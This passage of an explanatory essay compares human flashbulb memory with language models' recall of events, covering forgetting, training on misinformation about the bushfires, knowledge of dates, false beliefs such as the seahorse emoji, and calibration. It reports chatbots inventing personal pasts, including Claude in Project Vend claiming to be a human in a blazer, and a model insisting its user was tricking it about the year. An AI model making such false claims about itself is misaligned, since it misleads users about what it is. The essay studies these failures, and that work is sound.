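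O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found a similar trace of lost facts. They taught a small Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another, including one about a metal that melts when cooled. By the end, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when they had taught each fact by repeating a single statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

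In a further test, using varied examples to teach later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, whereas the way the researchers had taught the earlier fact had no clear effect. After repetitive later lessons, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the typical case, the statement of that fact still kept 69% of the log probability it had gained when the model learned it.

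Psychologists have no such measure of whether a person's memory still exists. When none of Harsch's cues brought back a student's original memory of hearing about the Challenger explosion, Harsch could not tell whether the memory was gone or still there but could not be retrieved.

Developers can also limit forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes it to a model drifting away from the text it originally learned from, and reports that training the model on text it generates itself greatly reduces forgetting. Most of the paper's experiments used tiny models, with at most 46 million parameters.

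### False posts about the Australian bushfires

The invented facts in these studies were harmless, but *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real misinformation about a widely covered event, the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts in January 2020 said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offenses, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

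Tian and Rizoiu further trained copies of a small language model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text. (The main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix gives Qwen2.5-1.5B.) The false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. The researchers ran each condition three times with different random seeds, then gave each resulting model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings, ten of which did not mention arson. Two people marked every answer without knowing which training the model had received, and they agreed on all the arrest claims.

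| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The original model made no such claims. After the false posts, the count ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across seeds, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. Even after the corrected posts, the models gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as after the false ones.

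Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the number 183. Others gave the number of people police had arrested for arson as 13 or 133. Searching the models' answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

Tian and Rizoiu tested which part of the posts caused the models to learn the false story. They wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately, and asked three models per condition four new questions.

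| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the number and the story separately, and the word "arrests" produced the false story even next to the correct number.

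Tian and Rizoiu also conclude that models retain the gist of a false story longer than its exact number. They asked the models trained on the false posts how many people police had charged, once early in training and once at the end. The models answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early on but in only 3 of 48 at the end, and most of the early 183 replies changed to 133. The researchers then checked whether each reply would lead to a wrong decision under a rule that depends on whether the number exceeds 50 or 100. Wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. They interpret this as the model losing the exact figure but keeping the idea that it was large.

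That interpretation goes a little too far. Wrong decisions rose even more after neutral text, from 55 to 68, which means much of the drift toward large numbers was not caused by the posts. The arson claims were also counted at only one point in training, so the counts show that the story can appear without the number, but not that it persisted as the number faded. The study covers one false claim and one small model, but its main result should still concern anyone who tests models for misinformation, because a model can stop generating a false figure and still generate the false story.

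### Loftus and misleading information

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus studied the misinformation effect, in which information that people receive after an event changes what they report about it. In 1974, she and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit" instead. A week later, 32% of the "smashed" group said they had seen broken glass, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of students who had not been asked about speed. The film showed no broken glass. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) cites this experiment and studies the effect in witness interviews conducted by chatbots.

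In the bushfire experiment, changing "charged" to "arrests" changed the story much as "smashed" did in Loftus's study. But the experiment shows a model learning a falsehood rather than replacing a correct memory with one, because the model had no experience of the fires and made no arson claims before it processed the posts. Loftus's students had watched the accident, so the question competed with their own memory of it.

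Psychologists disagree about whether misinformation replaces memories in people. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza ran experiments in which people saw, for example, a hammer and then read a text that called it a screwdriver. When the test offered a choice between the hammer and a wrench, these people did about as well as people who had read nothing misleading. The original memory had apparently survived, and some people had chosen the screwdriver in ordinary tests, which offered it alongside the hammer, because they trusted the text or didn't remember the tool they had seen. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that a wrong answer did not show that the earlier fact was gone.

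Tian and Rizoiu prefer a comparison with the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on a false explanation after someone has corrected it. They tested something similar by teaching models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then training them on the true ones. Afterwards, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. They also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule used seven of these answers to pick one of eight cities. But the rule picked the right capital only 10.8% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training on the true ones.

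In that experiment, the false statements had replaced every true statement about the capitals in the training text. When the researchers added false statements but kept the true ones, the corrected models scored 82.7%. News events are closer to this milder case, because accurate and inaccurate reports usually circulate together. Training on unrelated facts did not remove the errors. In one study, answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. So a model's errors, like people's, may need outside correction.

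### Models and the current date

A correct answer can also become wrong even though the model has not changed. For example, a model that names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics was right until the 2024 Paris games.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, asked four versions of the open model OLMo 2 about 18 facts of this kind, including the latest Olympic hosts, Nobel laureates and national leaders. Each answer implies a range of years. If a model names PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, for instance, the implied year is between 2018 and 2021. The researchers worded each question in three ways, which gave 54 answers per model, and compared them with the end of the training data in 2023.

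No model's answers consistently matched a single year. The versions without chat training gave up-to-date answers to 4% of the questions and outdated answers that were once correct to 81%. They invented answers to the other 15%. The chat versions declined to answer 54% of the questions, gave up-to-date answers to 25% and invented answers to 5%.

The models probably gave older answers because more had been written about earlier prizewinners. By 2023, people had been writing about those winners for years and about the newest for only a few months. If that explanation is right, these errors are the opposite of time-slice errors, because the models gave an earlier answer in place of the latest.

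Testing the models' grammar gave a more consistent result. The researchers gave 13 models without chat training the opening "In 1960 there", varied the year, and recorded when the models stopped favoring "was" over "is" or "will". On average, the switch came within about ten months of the end of the training data. Chat models could also state a year when asked. A version of OLMo trained with the date in its instructions stated the year the researchers put there 94.6% of the time, but its choice of tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Telling a model the date can therefore change the year it states without changing other signs of when its training text was written.

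### Chatbots on recent news

van Adrichem and colleagues cite two posts from 2025 about chatbots that got the date wrong. In September, the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2025. In November, Andrej Karpathy wrote that a model "refused to believe" it was 2025 and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it.

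Karpathy's model was Google's Gemini 3, and he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model found current news and accepted the date. These are anecdotes, so they can't show how often models deny recent events, but Karpathy's illustrates how search can help. It gave the model other sources that supported his claim, when before it had only his word to weigh against everything it had learned in training.

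Search can correct a model's answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights. In the bushfire study, when Tian and Rizoiu put an accurate explanation of the police categories into the prompt, none of the 12 answers from the misled models mentioned arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. The false story could return whenever the prompt lacked that explanation. Search also introduces new errors, such as retrieving the wrong source.

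### Errors that many people share

Some errors persist because many people make them. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), a paper on groups of language models, traces the name "Mandela effect" to Fiona Broome, a paranormal researcher. In 2009 she reported that she and hundreds of others remembered Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Mandela was released, became president of South Africa and died in 2013.

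Many people also remember a seahorse emoji, which has never existed. Futurism reported that in 2025 several chatbots said there was one, and that ChatGPT produced long, confused replies when it tried to display it. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Theia Vogel, who investigated the problem and proposed two explanations for the false belief. Models may have picked it up from people in their training text, or people and models may have separately assumed that the emoji exists because so many other sea animals have one.

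Vogel offered these as possibilities, and the chatbots' answers fit both. A better test would be to train a model on text with every mention of a seahorse emoji removed. If the model's answers still included the claim that the emoji exists, the model could not have copied the error.

To explain the confused replies, *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang, who argues that the model builds an internal vector combining "seahorse" and "emoji", as it would for a real emoji. No token matches that vector, so the software outputs a different emoji, such as a horse. The model then has to continue from a plainly wrong emoji. This explains the rambling but not why the model expected a seahorse emoji to exist.

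Copying is a more likely explanation for famous misquotations, such as "Play it again, Sam", which nobody says in *Casablanca*. General knowledge would not lead a model to those exact words, but many documents repeat them. *TruthfulQA* (2022), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, tested this kind of copying with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, including some about misquotations. Larger models generally gave fewer true answers. When the researchers changed a few words to make the questions ordinary, larger models did better than smaller ones, which suggests that they had learned the popular falsehoods more thoroughly. Those models are several generations old, and later stages of training have reduced such errors.

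*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 36 models notice changes to famous pictures, using 1,507 edited images and 474 originals. Some of the edited photographs had a public figure's face replaced with an artificial one. When asked who was in the picture, models still named the original person in up to 72.7% of their answers. Kimi-K3 did so 62.1% of the time. Even when it could tell that the new face, shown alone, was not that person, it judged the whole photograph authentic 63.6% of the time.

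Bao and colleagues call this a Mandela effect in models, but the comparison is loose. People who remember Mandela dying in prison are wrong about the past, whereas these models had correctly learned who was in the original photograph but reported that person instead of the face in the edited version. Adding a caption with the true event and date did not help the models explain what was wrong with an edited image. All 21 models in that test did better when the researchers also cropped away the familiar composition.

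## Does the comparison with flashbulb memory hold?

The case for comparing a model's recall of famous events with flashbulb memory has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In people, the importance of a public event keeps confidence high without keeping memories accurate.
2. In language models, wide coverage of an event raises confidence more than it raises accuracy.
3. In both, familiarity with the event, or ease in producing an answer, passes for knowledge.
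4. Readers should therefore treat a model's confident account of a famous event with the caution due to a flashbulb memory.

Talarico and Rubin found that flashbulb memories were about as consistent as everyday ones, so there is no special reason to disbelieve them. But a person's confidence does little to help identify which details have changed.

The conclusion would also follow from the premise about coverage alone. If models are overconfident about famous events, their users should be careful whatever people's memories are like. The human studies add a possible explanation and some ideas about what to measure.

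### Importance and coverage in people

Curci and Conway object that some memory research confuses an event's importance with heavy media coverage. Their example is the study by Schmolck and others of how people remembered the O. J. Simpson verdict. They ask why white undergraduates in Southern California should have formed a flashbulb memory of the verdict, since it had few consequences for them or, apparently, for their social group. In their view, researchers have to choose participants whom the news seriously engages emotionally, personally and culturally.

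A model has nothing at stake in any event, and an event's importance affects it only through the amount and content of the text about it. This weakens the comparison if people stay confident in their flashbulb memories because the event mattered to them personally, rather than because it was widely covered. Models would then have no equivalent of what sustains people's confidence.

The best reply is that media coverage may also contribute to people's confidence. In Day and Ross's study of Michael Jackson's death, later confidence correlated most strongly with rehearsal, a measure that included how many news stories people had seen. But people who cared about Jackson probably also watched more of the coverage, so the study can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of caring. That would require testing people's memories of a heavily covered event that hardly mattered to them.

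A more basic objection is that the human evidence concerns memories of hearing the news, whereas a model's knowledge is closer to memory of the event itself. This objection succeeds for central facts, since ten years after September 11 people still remembered its central facts well.

It has less force for details that are seldom repeated, such as the names of the airlines, which people steadily forgot. But the surveys didn't record how confident people were about the facts of the attack, so people may have known that they had forgotten. The first premise is therefore well supported for memories of hearing the news but untested for memories of facts, which are the kind that a model's knowledge resembles.

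### Coverage and accuracy in models

The premise about models is the weakest, because coverage clearly makes them more accurate. When Ni and colleagues compared questions about films with questions about basketball players, accuracy rose with popularity much faster than confidence did, so the models were most overconfident about the less popular subjects, the reverse of what the premise predicts.

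Famous wrong answers don't reliably cause more errors either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two scientists as possible answers, and scored each scientist's fame by combining page length, page views and external links. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61% of the questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors, depending on the model and settings. Those shares imply that the error rate was about a sixth to a half lower when the wrong scientist was more famous. Perhaps the models had learned enough about famous scientists to rule them out.

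In a seemingly contrary result, Abdallah and colleagues found that when the right choice was "none of the above", models picked it only 11% of the time and picked the most popular name 34% of the time. This is better evidence that models avoid "none of the above" than that fame attracts them. If each question offered three names, an even split of the remaining 89% would give each name about 30%.

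The second premise is therefore probably false as a general claim about famous and obscure subjects. A narrower version could still be true, in which an event's fame makes a model more confident about details that few documents mention, but not much more accurate about them. Averages over films and basketball players can't rule this out, because they don't compare well-covered and poorly covered facts about the same subject.

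The narrower version is plausible because the names of famous disasters prompted false damage reports, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy. But neither result shows that models are overconfident when they recall minor details of events.

Any claim about a model's confidence also depends on how that confidence is measured. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a stated confidence may reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty". The paper gives this as a limitation of its method and does not show how often it happens. People tend to write about famous events in an assured tone, and a model could reproduce that tone by stating "95%" while its token probabilities are spread over several answers.

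People's ratings may have a similar weakness, since Day and Ross suggest that people assume they remember important events well. A stated percentage is therefore a fair match for a survey rating, and it is also what a user would see. A gap only in stated percentages would still matter to users, but it would be evidence about how models express confidence, not about whether their probabilities are wrong.

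### Familiarity and knowledge

The evidence that people mistake familiarity for knowledge is mostly correlational. Emotion, vividness and rehearsal are all associated with confidence, but none of them improves consistency much. Models have no known counterpart to emotion or vividness. The obvious counterpart to rehearsal is the repetition of facts in training text, but repeating a true fact makes a model more likely to state it correctly. People who talked about Michael Jackson's death, by contrast, were not exposed again to the moment they heard the news.

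Some models do seem to answer because a name is familiar. Features for known names suppress refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example. But *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that a model can register that something is wrong with a false story about a familiar person. The researchers gave a model of Classical Chinese 92 prompts of each of three kinds and measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model finds a text less probable:

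perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 31.3 for real historical events, 74.7 for wholly invented ones, and 132.8 for invented events involving real people. False stories were less probable when they involved real people, so a familiar name was not enough to make a story seem true.

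A defender of the third premise can reply that reading a false statement differs from producing one. The researchers in this experiment supplied the false event, but a model answering a question produces its own text and will tend to choose something plausible. A signal inside the model also may not affect its answer, as with the Polish models that almost never refused a question about an invented name.

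The third premise is therefore too broad. Familiarity influences whether some models answer, but their internal states still differ between true and false statements. The human and model versions probably have different causes, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

### "Where were you on 9/11?"

The comparison reaches its limit when the question is where someone was when they heard the news. A person who answers wrongly still has a real experience to recall, and part of the answer may be right. A language model has no such experience, so if it describes a kitchen and a radio, the whole account is false as a description of its own past, however confident it sounds.

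Chatbots sometimes talk as if they had a personal past. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) built 960 opening messages from questions such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Another model then played the user and continued each conversation for five turns. In one example, a chatbot advising a user who was anxious at parties said that it steps outside for a few minutes when things get overwhelming.

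A study tested four chatbots from 2024 for humanlike behaviors. For most of these behaviors, more than half of the cases first appeared in the second turn or later. A researcher who asked a model only once where it was on September 11, and got a sensible denial, could therefore miss what it would say later in a friendly conversation. Current chatbots may behave differently.

A version of Claude made a more elaborate claim in 2025 while running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an "identity crisis" in which the model claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer and to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace in person to sign a contract. The address is the Simpsons', so at least one detail of this invented past came from fiction.

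A system with a separate memory store has more basis for saying "I remember", but saying it isn't evidence that the store works. For *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) ran a companion chatbot called Lita for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita had three layers of memory: facts about each user, a model of the user's habits, and a first-person story of how Lita itself was changing. The second and third layers were meant to strengthen an entry whenever a similar observation came in. They never did, because the software compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the Japanese entries had no spaces.

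Participants rated Lita's memory of earlier conversations at 67% of the scale, and the layer behind that memory worked. They rated "understood my interests" at the midpoint, although the store it relied on had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Only one of the nine participants agreed that Lita felt itself changing through its conversations. Participants could apparently judge some of the claims from Lita's behavior, but they could not see that two of the layers had failed.

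The September 11 question tests whether a model describes itself accurately, because a model has no personal memory of that day. A model could pass by saying it has no such memory and still name the wrong airline with great confidence when asked about the attacks. Researchers should leave the question out of tests of event recall.

### Remembering and knowing

This limiting case rests on the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between remembering and knowing. *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory* (Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving, 1997) describes remembering as "mentally traveling back in time" to re-experience an event. Tulving called the awareness that goes with it autonoetic, or self-knowing. Knowing relies on semantic memory and doesn't require re-experiencing the past.

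In experiments published in 1985, Tulving asked people to label each word they recalled or recognized from a list. They marked it R if they consciously remembered seeing it there and K if they knew it on some other basis. The share of R answers fell over a week, and people were more confident in the words they marked R. A flashbulb memory is a clear case of remembering in this sense, whereas people who name the airlines twenty years later usually just know them.

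Li and Li (2024), in *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model*, apply the distinction to language models. They conjecture that a model's weights correspond to semantic memory and its input context to episodic memory, because the context preserves the order in which information arrived. On their account, a date that a developer adds by further training is only a number to the model, not a recollection. If the conjecture is right, a model can have at most semantic memory of September 11, and it could have episodic memory only of the current conversation.

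Even there, models perform unevenly. In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave Mistral-7B one of Tulving's memory tests, which uses a list of 48 words and a series of cue words. When the list was in the same prompt as the question, the model accepted every listed word and no others. When the list came earlier in a chat, it accepted 46% of the listed words and between 41% and 50% of the others, so it no longer distinguished between them. People in Tulving's delayed test accepted 71% of the listed words and at most 20% of the others.

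In the delayed test, the model got no words right when asked for them by their position on the list, and in one run it named only fruits. Chauvet concludes that associations from training outweighed the traces of the list, though the limit on how much text the model could process may also have contributed. This was one small model, and newer ones handle long conversations much better.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether six open models could tell their own words from a user's. Each model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up, and later judged where the word had come from. The models identified all of their own words when they made this judgment right after each pair. When they made it after a block of pairs, without feedback, they identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, often attributing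 their own words to the user. In this delayed version, their confidence ratings no longer predicted whether a judgment was right.

That loss of connection between confidence and accuracy resembles the Challenger results. But this task, like the word lists given to GPT-4, tested how models use text in the prompt, not what they recall from their weights.

De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, disputes Tulving's account, arguing that episodic memory does not require this special awareness and that the concept of such awareness lacks validity. If he is right, saying that models aren't conscious is not enough to dismiss the comparison. The objection about hearing the news still holds, because a model has no past occasion to remember, whatever kind of awareness remembering requires.

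### A test of the comparison

No published study appears to have tested the narrower claim about poorly covered details of famous events. A test would need pairs of events, such as two industrial explosions, that are alike in kind, date and scale but differ in coverage. Almeida and colleagues' questions come with a country and a year, which would help in finding pairs.

For each event, researchers would write questions about central and peripheral details and have people rate how essential each detail is, as Hirst and colleagues did. They should also count how many documents mention each detail and match those counts between the famous event and the obscure one. Otherwise, a difference between the two events might only reflect how often the answer appeared in the model's training data. The model would answer several wordings of each question without web search. The researchers would record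 both its stated percentage and the total probability of all correct wordings of its answer.

The table shows how the results might look. All of the numbers are invented.

| Event and type of detail | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, central | .98 | .97 | .01 |
| Famous, peripheral | .90 | .70 | .20 |
| Obscure, central | .80 | .78 | .02 |
| Obscure, peripheral | .55 | .50 | .05 |

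On peripheral details, fame raises accuracy by .20 and confidence by .35, so it widens the gap by .15. On central details it narrows the gap by .01. The extra overconfidence that goes with peripheral details of a famous event is:

(.20 − .05) − (.01 − .02) = .16

In this example, the model is still right more often about the famous event, but its confidence would mislead a user about how accurate its answers are.

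The test would need many questions. With 100 peripheral questions for each kind of event, chance variation in the answers alone gives the .15 difference a standard error of about .07. With 400 of each, the standard error falls to about .03. Answers about the same event also tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers should spread the questions over many events.

The flashbulb pattern combines a gap in the averages with confidence that hardly separated consistent people from inconsistent ones. To match the second part, a model's AUROC would have to be closer to 0.5 on peripheral details of famous events than on those of obscure events.

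Models trained only on text up to a given year would show whether coverage causes the gap. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. To keep later knowledge out of the chat versions, the researchers built the practice questions and answers for each model from that year's own documents. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) offer similar models with a chat interface and fixed, public weights, so anyone could prompt the models for a stated confidence and repeat the test later.

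The 2020 explosion in Beirut would suit this part of the test. The training data of a model with a 2019 cutoff can't include it, so any confidence in the model's answers comes from the wording of the question and general knowledge of explosions. That confidence gives a baseline for the models from 2020 onwards. The earlier models would probably invent an answer instead of declining, as Yan and colleagues' 2024 model did when asked about Claude Code, a product released in February 2025.

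However, these models may have too little knowledge for the test to work. The DatedGPT chat models in Yan and colleagues' main results score 23% to 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. They might get almost every peripheral question wrong, which would make overconfidence look universal.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *A Language Model from 1913* with a larger model of 7.24 billion parameters. They collected 2,344 dated historical events and tested recall on 1,744 that a modern Gemini model could identify. The best chat version of their model gave the right year and some correct further information for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, did so for 34.5%.

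Text written after a model's cutoff date can also end up in its training data. The 1913 model produced information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the error to a long-running publication that a library had filed under the year it began. Such leaks were rare, but a single one could make the baseline for an event unreliable. Yan and colleagues avoid this particular problem by sorting web pages by the date software collected them.

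To see how one model changes over time, researchers would need checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developer saves during training, rather than separately trained models. They could test each checkpoint and record whether confidence in a peripheral detail rises before accuracy does. They would still need large current models for the main comparison, since those know enough peripheral details to get some right.

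The possible results would have quite different implications:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A wider gap on peripheral details of famous events, with equal coverage of the details | Supports the comparison |
| Confidence and accuracy rise together with fame | Coverage helps, and the comparison fails |
| A wider gap for obscure events, on peripheral details too | Sinks the comparison, since models have the opposite problem |
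| A wider gap in stated percentages but not in token probabilities | Fame affects how models express confidence |
| An equally wide gap in models from before the event | The question's wording causes it, not coverage |

Even the first result would support only the half of the comparison that concerns models. People should also answer the same questions and rate their confidence in each answer. If people were appropriately unsure of the airlines' names while models were certain, the models would be overconfident in a way that human event memory is not.
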